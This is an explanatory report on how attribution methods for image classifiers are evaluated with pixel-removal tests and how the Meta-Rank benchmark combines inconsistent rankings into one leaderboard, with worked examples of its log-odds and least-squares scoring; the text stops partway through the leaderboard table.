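# Combining rankings from many tests to compare attribution methods

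## What does it mean for one attribution method to be better than another?

An attribution method gives each part of a model's input a score for its contribution to the model's output. Researchers mostly apply these methods to neural networks, because nobody can interpret a network's millions of learned parameters by reading them. Very often the networks are image classifiers, where the parts of the input are pixels. Different methods often give conflicting scores for the same picture and model, so researchers run tests to find out which methods to trust. The tests conflict too, because a method that does well on one dataset or model can do badly on another. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with Meta-Rank, a benchmark that runs many tests and combines the resulting rankings into one leaderboard. Whether that leaderboard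 can be trusted depends first on what a single ranking measures.

### Attribution maps

Suppose a classifier labels a 224-by-224-pixel photograph of a bird "bird". An attribution method takes the classifier, the photograph and the label, and returns a grid with one number for each of the 50,176 pixels. Some methods return three numbers per pixel, one for each colour channel, and the tester has to merge them. The grid can be plotted in colour as an attribution map, or heatmap. High numbers on the beak and the wing mean that, according to the method, those pixels did most to produce the label.

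Meta-Rank compares eight methods. Most start from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one pixel changes slightly.

- Saliency uses the gradient itself as the score.
- Input×Gradient multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over a series of images that runs from a reference (often plain black) to the real picture, then multiplies that average by the pixel's difference from the reference.
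- Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient backwards through the network, layer by layer, and sets negative values to zero on the way.
- DeepLift compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference image, and passes the difference in output back to the pixels in proportion to their share in it.
- Deconvolution runs the network's filters in reverse, which projects the activity of the later layers back onto the image.
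- LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) splits the output score among the neurons of the layer below according to how much each one fed in, and repeats this until it reaches the pixels.
- Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by a coarse map of the regions that mattered in a late layer.

Saliency and Input×Gradient can disagree even on a model with two input pixels. Suppose the output is 3a + b and the image has a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. Saliency gives the first pixel a score of 3 and the second a score of 1. Input×Gradient gives them 0.3 and 0.9, which reverses the order. Neither ranking is wrong, because Saliency measures how sensitive the output is to a pixel, Input×Gradient measures how much of the current output the pixel supplies, and "contribution" can mean either.

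### Why nobody can look up the right answer

We can see exactly what the two-pixel model does, but we can't do this for a trained network. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if we already knew what was important to the model, we would not need to estimate it.

Looking at the map does not help much either. Suppose the highest scores in the bird photograph fall on the branch. The classifier may have relied on branches, in which case the map is correct and has exposed a flaw in the classifier, or it may have relied on the bird, in which case the map is wrong. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that visual inspection cannot separate these cases. Similarly, a map that neatly covers the bird may look right and still have little to do with what the classifier computed. Comparing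 maps with regions that people have marked as important has the same problem, since networks can use cues that no person would choose.

One way to know the correct attribution scores is to build the network by hand. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) pairs artificial datasets with small networks built this way, and for many of them the correct scores follow from the design. But each network isolates one simple kind of behaviour, so a method's success on them is weak evidence that it will succeed on a large network trained on photographs.

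For trained networks, researchers therefore fall back on tests of faithfulness, the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model used. These tests are indirect, and none is an agreed standard. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications on the automatic evaluation of explanations and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. For images, the most popular tests remove pixels.

### Removal tests, step by step

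If a pixel mattered to the model, the model should do worse without it. A removal test turns this idea into a number:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image in a test set, and sort the pixels of each image by their scores.
2. Remove a share of the pixels, say a quarter. A classifier needs a complete grid of numbers, so "removing" a pixel means overwriting it, for instance with zero, with the average colour or with a blurred copy of the picture.
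3. Run the classifier on the altered images and record its accuracy.
4. Repeat with larger shares, and draw the curve of accuracy against the share removed.
5. Compute the area under that curve.

The test can remove pixels in two orders. MoRF (most relevant first) removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so accuracy should drop fast and a small area under the accuracy curve is good. LeRF (least relevant first) removes the lowest-scoring pixels first, so accuracy should hold up for as long as possible and a large area is good.

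Here are invented results for two methods, A and B, on a classifier that is right 80% of the time on intact images.

| Share removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF, method A | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 27.5 |
| MoRF, method B | 80 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 32.5 |
| LeRF, method A | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| LeRF, method B | 80 | 70 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 50 |

The area is the average height of the curve, calculated by adding half the first value, the three middle values and half the last value, then dividing by four. For method A under MoRF, this is (40 + 40 + 20 + 10 + 0) / 4 = 27.5. A ranks first under MoRF because its area is smaller, while B ranks first under LeRF because its area is larger. The rankings can differ without anything having gone wrong, since A may be good at finding the few pixels that determine the decision and B at recognising pixels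 that don't affect it. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, also allow for this and add that perfect agreement between the two orders might not be desirable.

Many papers use a similar pair of tests called Deletion and Insertion. These typically measure the model's output for a particular class on each image, whereas MoRF and LeRF as described above measure accuracy over a dataset. Deletion removes the top-scoring pixels first, like MoRF. Insertion starts from an empty image and restores the top-scoring pixels first, so with the same filling it produces the LeRF images in reverse order. In practice, Deletion and Insertion often use different fillings. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) follows the usual convention of zeros for Deletion and blur for Insertion.

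The choice of filling can change which method ranks the pixels correctly. In the two-pixel model, setting the second pixel to zero lowers the output by 0.9 and setting the first to zero lowers it by only 0.3, so Input×Gradient has the right order. If we instead add the same amount of random noise to either pixel, the output changes three times as much for the first pixel as for the second, so Saliency has the right order. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this for linear models in *Back to the Baseline*. Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and two other methods get the best possible Deletion score when the filling is zeros. When the filling is added uniform noise, Saliency and SmoothGrad, a variant that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, get the best possible score.

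### The trouble with damaged images

A photograph with half its pixels blanked out looks unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Accuracy may fall because the important pixels are gone or just because the image is unusual, and we can't tell which from the accuracy curve.

Hooker and colleagues measured how large the second effect can be. Their classifier reached 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. When they overwrote a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new classifier trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining 10% of the pixels still held most of the information needed for the task. The first classifier's drop in accuracy is therefore very poor evidence that the missing pixels were important. The figures don't divide the drop exactly into two causes, because the new classifier had learned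 to work with sparse pixels, which the old one never had to do.

Their remedy was ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain. For each attribution method and each share of pixels, ROAR overwrites the top-scoring pixels in both the training and test images, trains a new network on the modified training images, and measures its accuracy on the modified test images. Hooker and colleagues checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using a deliberately wrong ranking that put the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held steady until all twelve useless features were gone. ROAR requires a lot of computation. The main study needed 540 modified image datasets, with five networks trained from scratch for each setting. Another problem is that ROAR measures the accuracy of a new network,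 while the attribution maps describe the original one. And if several pixels carry the same information, accuracy may not change until all of them are removed.

Rong and colleagues found that the removed areas can also leak the answer. If a classifier must determine whether an object is on the left or the right, a good attribution method marks the object, ROAR blanks it out, and the retrained network can get the answer from the position of the blank patch. Accuracy stays high, so the good method gets a bad score. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, they trained a network on only the shapes of the removed areas. For one method, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

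Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD (RemOve And Debias), which hides the edges of the removed area and skips the retraining. ROAD replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting the four direct neighbours 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. Where neighbours are missing too, it solves a system of linear equations for all missing pixels at once. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot learn to spot the smooth patches. They call this noisy linear imputation. On CIFAR-10, it raised the Spearman correlation between the MoRF and LeRF rankings (1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones) from about 0 to 0.58, in under 1% of ROAR's computing time.

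Duan and colleagues tried ROAD on larger images and decided not to use it in Meta-Rank. They argue that a filled-in pixel still has content, so nothing has really been removed. Running times also rose to hours, and on one combination of dataset and model, LRP ranked first under MoRF and last under LeRF. They also object that for several methods, including Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient, accuracy fell faster under LeRF than under MoRF, which they call contrary to the facts. This objection is weaker than the others because it assumes that these methods work, which is what the test is meant to find out. They use plain removal instead, hoping that its bias matters less over a wide range of tests.

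A more awkward problem for both procedures is that a method can gain on other methods simply by producing smoother maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred attribution maps before testing them. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. This is probably because blurred maps lead to the removal of connected patches, which destroys more of an object than removing scattered dots. When the researchers randomly removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs, without using a model to choose the pixels, a retrained network still reached 71% accuracy if the missing pixels were scattered, but only 28% if they formed a single rectangle.

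### What researchers use now

ROAR and ROAD remain important for the problems they exposed, but the plain tests are still more common. Picard and colleagues describe Insertion and Deletion as the most popular faithfulness metrics, even though none of the existing fillings they tried both removed information and kept the images close to normal. *DAVE* (2026) uses deletion curves for vision transformers, a newer type of image network that Meta-Rank leaves out. *MambaLIFT* (2026) computes areas under MoRF and LeRF curves with the average colour as the filling, then repeats the whole comparison with blur as a check.

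One alternative, in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), still trains on damaged images but chooses the damage independently of any attribution method, so one network can be used to test them all. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) offers another. It reports, among other metrics, the correlation between the scores of perturbed regions and the resulting change in output, and warns that every way of perturbing an image introduces its own bias.

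*Learn to Rank* (2026) reports Insertion and Deletion separately, and also subtracts one area from the other to get a single score. In the invented example, this gives 40 − 27.5 = 12.5 for method A and 50 − 32.5 = 17.5 for method B, so B ranks higher. The subtraction resolves the disagreement between the two removal orders, on one dataset and one model, by weighting a point of area equally in both.

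Rankings still differ between datasets and between models. Duan and colleagues call each combination of a dataset, a model and an evaluation protocol (MoRF or LeRF) a test case, and each test case yields its own ranking of the methods. Meta-Rank has 26 test cases, so someone choosing among the eight methods starts with 26 rankings, and the rankings alone don't determine how to combine them into one.

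## How much does the ranking of methods change from one test to the next?

Duan and colleagues measured how much the ranking changes on nine combinations of dataset and model, using three networks (ResNet-18, Inception-v4 and VGG-19) for each of three datasets (ImageNet, the food photographs of Food-101, and the aerial and satellite pictures of NWPU-RESISC45). For each combination, they ranked the eight methods by the area under the accuracy curve, once under MoRF and once under LeRF. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between pairs of rankings.

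For two rankings of eight methods, the correlation is 1 − S/84, where S is the sum of the squared differences between each method's two positions. If two neighbouring methods swap places, S is 2 and the correlation is 0.98. If the method in first place drops to last and the others each move up one place, S is 49 + 7 = 56 and the correlation is only 0.33, even though the other seven are still in the same order.

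Duan and colleagues call a correlation above 0.8 strong, one between 0.6 and 0.8 moderate, and anything lower weak. They changed one thing at a time:

| What changes | What stays the same | Comparisons | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dataset and removal order | 18 | 2 |
| Dataset | Model and removal order | 18 | 5 |
| Removal order (MoRF or LeRF) | Dataset and model | 9 | 0 |

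Both of the strong correlations between models were between ResNet-18 and Inception-v4 on Food-101, one under each removal order.

Some methods' ranks changed a lot with the model or dataset. Under MoRF on ImageNet, LRP came last with Inception-v4 but did much better with ResNet-18 and VGG-19. Guided Backpropagation did very well with VGG-19 on ImageNet but was third from last with the same model on Food-101. Integrated Gradients and Guided Grad-CAM were about equal on Food-101 with ResNet-18 but far apart with VGG-19.

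The ranking hardly changed, however, within a single training run. Duan and colleagues saved copies of ResNet-18 (checkpoints) after 50, 100, 150 and 200 passes through the NWPU-RESISC45 training images, and ranked the methods on each copy. Under both removal orders, the final ranking differed in only one respect from the rankings at 100 and 150 passes, and slightly more from the ranking at 50. They report the same pattern for Inception-v4 on NWPU-RESISC45 and ResNet-18 on Food-101. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because their training schedule makes smaller and smaller changes to the network over the run, so the last checkpoints are probably nearly the same network.

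### What a correlation over eight methods can show

If we picked two of the 40,320 possible orders of eight methods at random, their correlation would be 0.74 or stronger, positive or negative, slightly less than 5% of the time. So by the usual standard (two-sided significance at the 5% level), a correlation must reach about 0.74 to count as evidence that two rankings are related. Every correlation that Duan and colleagues call weak is below this threshold, and so is much of the range they call moderate.

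Those rankings may still be related, because eight methods are too few to measure the correlation precisely. If we treat the eight as a random sample of the methods people might want to compare, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible, by a standard approximation, with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9. We can therefore infer very little from a weak measured correlation about how well the two tests would agree on a longer list of methods.

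The counts in the table are more informative than any single correlation. Two random orders have a correlation above 0.8 about once in a hundred tries, so 18 comparisons of unrelated rankings would produce 0.2 strong correlations on average. Duan and colleagues found two between models and five between datasets. This isn't a proper significance test, because each ranking takes part in several comparisons, but it suggests that the rankings have something in common. The result for MoRF and LeRF is harder to interpret, because zero strong correlations out of nine is likely both if the rankings are unrelated and if their true agreement is moderate.

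### Does ROAD make the rankings agree?

Duan and colleagues tested whether crude pixel removal was causing the disagreement by using ROAD, a more careful procedure that fills each gap from the neighbouring pixels. They ran it on four test cases: ResNet-18 on NWPU-RESISC45 and Inception-v4 on Food-101, each under MoRF and LeRF. None of the six correlations between the four rankings was strong. They concluded that ROAD alone can't settle how methods compare across cases, and that a benchmark combining many cases is needed.

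Six correlations are little evidence for this. Four compare rankings that differ in both dataset and model, so we can't tell which of the two changed the ranking. The other two compare MoRF with LeRF on the same network, which is the kind of agreement that Rong and colleagues designed ROAD to improve. But even the 0.58 they reached on CIFAR-10 would count as weak on Duan and colleagues' scale, so a correlation below 0.8 doesn't contradict the original claim.

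On Food-101 with Inception-v4, LRP drops from first under MoRF to last under LeRF. By the arithmetic above, this drop also limits one of these two correlations to at most 0.33, however well the other seven methods agree. Duan and colleagues describe ROAD's results under the two removal orders as generally consistent, though not identical in detail.

### Larger comparisons, and other kinds of model

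*Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) ranked 16 maps on 15 combinations of dataset and model. Fourteen maps came from attribution methods, and two were dummies included as a check. The combinations covered three datasets (ImageNet, photographs of pets, and chest X-rays) and five networks.

The researchers used four tests, three of which were versions of Deletion and Insertion. The fourth, which they designed themselves, removes no pixels. It makes each pixel brighter or darker by one step out of 255, in whichever direction should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. It then undoes these changes in the order of the attribution map's scores, so a good map restores the model's confidence quickly.

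They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of methods that two rankings put in the same order minus the share put in opposite orders. The last column below converts the average tau into the share of pairs in the same order, which would be 50% for unrelated rankings.

| Test | Average tau | Spread | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.236 | 0.409 | 62% |
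| Insertion into a black image | 0.353 | 0.431 | 68% |
| Insertion into a blurred image | 0.432 | 0.314 | 72% |
| One-step perturbation | 0.466 | 0.252 | 73% |

These numbers are not directly comparable with Duan and colleagues' correlations. When the first of eight methods drops to last, for example, Spearman's measure gives 0.33 but tau gives 0.5, since only 7 of the 28 pairs change order. Nieradzik and colleagues also averaged over all pairs of combinations, including those that differ in both dataset and model. Still, in both studies the rankings agree more often than chance would predict, but far from always. For Deletion the spread is larger than the average, so a good many pairs of rankings must have been unrelated or opposed.

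*Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) looked more closely at datasets, testing 16 methods on eight of them with 256 images from each. It used the same type of small network for MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothes), whose images are the same size. On MNIST, most methods clearly beat a random map on nearly all the tests, but on FashionMNIST, a group that included Guided Backpropagation, Deconvolution and SmoothGrad did much worse than the rest.

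Gevaert and colleagues also compared two closely related methods, DeepLift and DeepSHAP, image by image. DeepSHAP runs DeepLift against several reference images and averages the results, which takes much more computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better than DeepLift on 60–80% of the images in most tests. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST DeepLift scored better on most images in almost every test. They conclude that people should rerun the tests for each use instead of assuming that a result from one dataset or model will hold for another.

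One of Gevaert and colleagues' findings seems to contradict Duan and colleagues, but the two groups correlated different things. Gevaert and colleagues took one method at a time, checked whether it did well on the same images under both MoRF and LeRF, and averaged the result over the methods. They found the scores so closely related that they recommend running only one of the two removal orders to save computing time. Duan and colleagues checked whether the methods ranked in the same order under both, and found no strong correlation in nine attempts. Both results are possible together, because method A could beat method B on every image under MoRF and lose to it on every image under LeRF, even if each method scored best on the same images both times. Gevaert and colleagues' result therefore doesn't justify dropping one of the removal orders when the goal is to rank methods.

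Rankings also change in work on language models. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compares four methods that score how much each passage in a prompt contributed to the model's answer. One of its measures, Drop@1, removes the top-scoring passage and records how far the log-probability of the answer falls, much like the first step of MoRF. By this measure, ContextCite came first on all three main datasets with Llama 3 8B, but AttriBoT came first on all three with Qwen3 8B.

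Changing the measure affected the ranking even more. When Trinh and colleagues removed the top three passages on Qwen3 8B, AttriBoT still came first on all three datasets, and TokenShapley came last on two of them. They also proposed the attribution preservation score, which combines whether the top passages are sufficient and necessary for a correct answer with whether the passages keep their order after the model has learned some of the same information in training. By this measure, again with three passages, TokenShapley came first with 0.47 and AttriBoT came last with 0.38.

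This reversal is striking, but the new score may not be the only cause, because Trinh and colleagues calculated it on a separate set of cybersecurity questions. TokenShapley also led the second-place method by only 0.02, and it came last with one passage instead of three.

### Real differences, biased tests or noise?

The ranking could change from test to test for three reasons. Some methods may really describe some models better than others. The test may be biased in ways that differ from case to case. Or the methods may perform so similarly that their order is partly luck. The reason matters because adding more test cases reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove a real difference between models.

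Some changes in ranking may be real, because a method may suit some networks better than others. LRP's rule for passing scores back, for instance, may work less well for some designs. The best evidence comes from a test that removes no pixels, since removal bias cannot explain its results. Gevaert and colleagues replaced each network's parameters with random ones and checked whether the attribution maps changed. A method that reflects what the network has learned should give a very different map afterwards. XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, passed this check on MNIST but failed it on other datasets. XRAI's behavior therefore did change, but the network also differed between MNIST and the datasets with larger images, so we can't separate the effect of the dataset from that of the network.

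The reversal between DeepSHAP and DeepLift also points to a real difference. It was statistically significant, and it showed up on almost every test, so a single faulty test is unlikely to explain it. But most of those tests overwrite pixels in some way, so they could share a fault.

Dummy maps can reveal a biased test, because a map that ignores the model should rank near the bottom. Nieradzik and colleagues used a map of random numbers and one that marks the edges in the picture. Under Deletion, the random map came last in only 2 of the 15 combinations, and on average it scored slightly better than Grad-CAM. This probably reflects bias in Deletion rather than real methods that are no better than random, because the random map came last all 15 times under the one-step perturbation test, with the same networks and methods. Insertion into a blurred image put it last in 12 of the 15 and failed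 for certain networks, as we would expect if the bias varies from case to case. Duan and colleagues accept that the bias from removing pixels varies in this way and is hard to measure.

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, got similar results with three dummy methods: a random map, an edge filter and a blob in the middle of the image. They ran 14 metrics on these and nine real methods, using ResNet-50 and VGG-16 on ImageNet and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. None of the faithfulness metrics ranked all three dummies badly every time. Pixel Flipping, another name for Deletion, gave the random map a good rank with ResNet-50. Another metric, which measures how steadily the model's confidence rises as pixels are added in order of importance, ranked the blob first on one dataset and last on the other.

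The blob is a less convincing check than the random map. People tend to photograph things in the middle of the frame, so a central blob is more likely than a random map to cover the pixels that a classifier uses, even though neither contains any information about the classifier.

Choosing the test whose rankings agree best can help, but a test can also be consistent because it always favours the same methods. Switching from Deletion to Nieradzik and colleagues' test raised the average tau from 0.236 to 0.466 with the same methods, datasets and networks, so that part of the disagreement must have come from the test. Their test also put SmoothGrad first and the plain gradient second on all three datasets, averaged over the networks. In a linear model, as with added noise in the two-pixel model, equal changes to the pixels matter in proportion to the gradient, so a map that ranks pixels by gradient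 size gets a perfect score by construction. Deep networks are not linear, but they often behave as if they were under changes as small as the ones this test makes.

Trinh and colleagues raise the same worry about language models. AttriBoT estimates the effect of leaving out one passage, and Drop@1 measures almost exactly that, so AttriBoT's good results on Drop@1 are partly due to this similarity.

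Bias can also depend on what is in the pictures. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared seven methods on 500 close-up photographs of skin, all with the same network. The score was the overlap between the map and the outline of the skin lesion, so it did not measure faithfulness. Blur IG, a variant of Integrated Gradients, ranked second for small lesions and sixth for large ones, while Grad-CAM moved from sixth to third. The Spearman correlation between the two orders is 0.36. Grad-CAM's coarse maps overlap large targets more easily than small ones, so the order may have changed without any change in how well the methods explain the network. A removal test could have a similar weakness if the important objects fill the frame in one dataset and only a corner of it in another.

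Some changes in ranking may be noise, because a ranking doesn't show how close the methods are. Aksoy found no statistically significant difference between Grad-CAM and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, or between Blur IG and Guided IG, even with 500 images. The methods in each pair are next to each other in the overall ranking, and a new set of images could easily reverse their order. Stassin and colleagues found the methods extremely close together on VGG-16, so some of the apparent disagreement between VGG-16 and ResNet-50 may come from near-ties.

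Gevaert and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistently each test ranks the methods across images. Alpha is 1 if a test ranks the methods identically on every image and 0 if the rankings are random. Most tests were more consistent on MNIST and FashionMNIST than on the other datasets, and the two Insertion tests had low alpha on almost every dataset. When a test's order varies a lot between images, the final ranking depends more on which images the researchers picked. Not all of this variation is noise, though, since a method may really explain some images better than others.

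The checkpoint results show that small changes to a network late in training barely affect the ranking, which rules out one source of noise but not bias. A test that ranks the wrong method too high on a network will probably do so again on a slightly older copy of it. The results also don't show how much the ranking depends on the images or on the random starting point of training, because all the checkpoints in a comparison come from a single run. To find that out, researchers would have to train ResNet-18 from a different starting point, draw new test images and rank the methods again. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the change in ranking between ResNet-18 and VGG-19 is due to their different designs, and how much would also appear between two separately trained copies of ResNet-18.

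## How does Meta-Rank turn many rankings into one score?

Meta-Rank combines the rankings without first establishing why they differ. It counts how often each method ranks above each of the others, then looks for one score per method that reproduces those counts as well as possible. The procedure has six steps:

1. In each test case, rank all the methods by the area under the accuracy curve, smallest first under MoRF and largest first under LeRF.
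2. For each pair of methods, compute the win fraction P, which is the share of test cases in which the first method ranks above the second.
3. Convert the win fraction to log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)).
4. Write one equation for each pair: the first method's score minus the second's equals the log-odds.
5. Solve the equations.
6. Sort the methods by score, highest first.

The first four steps and the last are simple arithmetic. The fifth is harder, because the equations usually contradict one another, and Duan and colleagues don't say how they solved them.

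### Counting wins

Ranking the methods in each test case discards the margins between their scores. In the invented removal test earlier, the areas under MoRF were 27.5 and 32.5, and the smaller one counts as a win, just as it would if the areas were 27.5 and 27.6. Counting wins then discards the distance between positions, since the first-ranked method gets the same credit for beating the second as for beating the eighth.

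The win fraction is the share of the chosen test cases in which one method beats another, though Duan and colleagues call it the probability that one method outperforms another. With 26 cases, it can only be a multiple of 1/26. Their formula gives neither method a win if the two tie in a test case. Exact ties between areas should be rare, and the usual fix is to give each method half a win.

To see the whole procedure at work, suppose we run four methods through 20 test cases and get six different rankings. (The methods are invented, and A and B here are not the A and B of the earlier example.)

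| Number of test cases | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | D | A | B | C |
| 5 | B | D | A | C |
| 4 | B | A | C | D |
| 4 | A | C | B | D |
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 1 | C | B | A | D |

A ranks above C in every row except the last, so A beats C by 19 to 1. The win fraction is 0.95, the odds are 19 to 1, and the log-odds are ln 19 = 2.944. The other pairs work the same way:

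| Pair | Wins | Win fraction of the first | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 10–10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A against C | 19–1 | 0.95 | 2.944 |
| A against D | 10–10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B against C | 15–5 | 0.75 | 1.099 |
| B against D | 15–5 | 0.75 | 1.099 |
| C against D | 10–10 | 0.50 | 0 |

When two methods beat each other equally often, the log-odds are 0. Reversing the order of the pair flips the sign, so C against A is −2.944. The example includes no pair in which one method wins all 20 cases, because that would make the log-odds infinite.

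### Why the equations have no exact solution

Each row of the last table gives one equation. In the first, A's score minus B's score is 0. In the second, A's score minus C's score is 2.944, and so on for the other rows. This gives six equations for four unknown scores. With m methods there are m(m − 1)/2 equations, so Meta-Rank's eight methods give 28.

The six equations can't all hold. A and B must have equal scores, and B must be 1.099 above C, so A must be 1.099 above C as well. But the second equation puts A 2.944 above C.

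Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) studied the general form of this problem in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, with voters and films in place of test cases and attribution methods. They show that when every pair has a result, an exact solution exists only if every group of three is consistent. For methods X, Y and Z, the log-odds of X against Y plus those of Y against Z must equal those of X against Z. Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds. If X beats Y by 15 to 5 and Y beats Z by 15 to 5, the odds are 3 to 1 each time, so X must beat Z at 9 to 1, or 18 wins to 2. A result of 17 to 3 would rule out an exact solution.

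Jiang and colleagues' rule works like exchange rates in a market that offers no free profit, where changing dollars into euros and then yen must give the same amount as changing dollars directly into yen. Currency traders have an incentive to remove any mismatch, but nothing makes the results of removal tests consistent in this way. With eight methods, all 56 groups of three would have to be consistent at once.

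The equations also don't determine where zero is, because they involve only differences between scores. If we added 10 to all four scores, every difference would stay the same. We therefore need a convention, and a common one is to make the scores add up to zero.

Duan and colleagues write that they obtain the scores by solving the system of equations, and that the result is unique. But the equations contradict one another, so no set of scores can satisfy them all, and they don't fix the position of zero, so the scores can't be unique. "Solving" must mean finding the scores that come closest to satisfying all the equations. There is more than one way to measure closeness, and Duan and colleagues don't specify theirs in the paper or its supplement. The code they released on GitHub would show which one they used.

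### The least-squares answer

The standard way to choose the scores is least squares. The error in each equation is the difference between the two scores minus the log-odds, and we choose the scores that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

Psychologists have long used this approach to build a scale from people's judgments about pairs of things. Louis Thurstone proposed a way to calculate the scores, and Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the method of paired comparisons*, showed that his method gives the least-squares solution. Thurstone converted win fractions with the normal curve, but Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, point out that the same calculation works with log-odds.

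The derivation is short. Write s(p) for the score of method p, and L(p,q) for the log-odds of p against q. We want to minimise the sum, over all pairs, of

(s(p) − s(q) − L(p,q))²

At the minimum, a tiny change to any one score makes no difference to the total, so the derivative with respect to s(p) must be zero. Only the m − 1 pairs that include p contain s(p), which gives

sum over all q other than p of (s(p) − s(q) − L(p,q)) = 0

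In words, each method's errors against its opponents must cancel out. Collecting the terms gives

(m − 1) × s(p) − (sum of the other methods' scores) = sum of p's log-odds

Because all the scores add up to zero, the other methods' scores must add up to −s(p). The left side is therefore (m − 1) × s(p) + s(p), or m × s(p), and we get

s(p) = (sum of p's log-odds against all the other methods) / m

Computing the scores therefore doesn't require solving a system of equations. A method's score is its total log-odds divided by the number of methods, m. Dividing by m rather than m − 1 is equivalent to including a tie between each method and itself. The formula weights every pair equally, which makes sense when every pair has been compared on the same number of test cases. Jiang and colleagues reach the same result under the same conditions, except for a minus sign, because they subtract the scores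 in the opposite order. Tsukida and Gupta print two versions of the formula, and the one for scores that add up to zero has its sign reversed, so using it as printed would reverse the ranking.

For the four invented methods, the calculation looks like this:

| Method | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0 | 2.944 | 0 | 2.944 | 0.736 |
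| B | 0 | – | 1.099 | 1.099 | 2.197 | 0.549 |
| D | 0 | −1.099 | 0 | – | −1.099 | −0.275 |
| C | −2.944 | −1.099 | – | 0 | −4.043 | −1.011 |

A comes first, then B, D and C. (The totals use unrounded log-odds, which is why B's is 2.197 and not 2.198.)

These scores are a compromise, and some of the errors are large:

| Pair | Log-odds | Difference between scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0 | 0.187 |
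| A against C | 2.944 | 1.747 |
| A against D | 0 | 1.011 |
| B against C | 1.099 | 1.560 |
| B against D | 1.099 | 0.824 |
| C against D | 0 | −0.736 |

A scores more than a point above D, although each beat the other ten times. Jiang and colleagues use the size of the errors to judge how far to trust the scores, and here the squared errors come to 30% of the squared log-odds. Duan and colleagues don't report this figure for Meta-Rank.

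### How a tie turns into a lead

A also outranks B, although their direct record is 10–10. Subtracting one score's formula from the other's shows where the lead comes from. The difference between the scores of p and q is an average over routes from p to q. The direct comparison, L(p,q), counts twice, and each other method r adds one indirect route, L(p,r) + L(r,q), which counts once. We then divide the sum by m.

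For A and B, the direct route gives 0. The route through C gives 2.944 − 1.099 = 1.846 (from the unrounded values), because A beat C by more than B did. The route through D gives 0 − 1.099 = −1.099, because A drew with D while B beat D. A's lead over B is the average, (0 + 0 + 1.846 − 1.099)/4 = 0.187.

Much of the gap between two methods can therefore come from their results against other methods. The direct comparison has half the weight with four methods but only a quarter with eight, where the six indirect routes supply the rest. Indirect evidence is valuable when two methods have rarely been compared directly, as with chess players who have played few games against each other. In Meta-Rank, every method is compared with every other in all 26 test cases, so no comparisons are missing, and the indirect routes count only because all the methods are placed on one line.

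A's lead also depends on squaring the errors. Squaring gives large errors much more influence than small ones, so the scores shift to fit A's 19–1 record against C more closely. Jiang and colleagues also discuss minimising the sum of the absolute errors, which is less sensitive to extreme values. In the example, this rule ties A and B at 0.549 and C and D at −0.549. There is no longer a single winner, although the rankings, win fractions and log-odds are unchanged, so the solving step that Duan and colleagues left out can affect the result.

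### The published leaderboard

Duan and colleagues applied the procedure to eight methods and 26 test cases (13 combinations of dataset and model, each under MoRF and LeRF). The last column below, added for this report, gives the win fraction that would produce the gap between each method and the next one down, using the formula P = 1/(1 + e^(−gap)).

| Rank | Method | Meta-Rank score | Gap to the next method | Win fraction implied by the gap |
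|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Input×Gradient | 2.3200 | 0.2464 | 56% |
| 2 | Integrated Gradients | 2.0736 | 0.9956 | 73% |
| 3 | DeepLift | 1.0780 | 1.1263 | 76% |
| 4 | Saliency | −0.0483 | 0.1751 | 54% |
| 5 | LRP | −0.2234 | 0.0351 | 51% |
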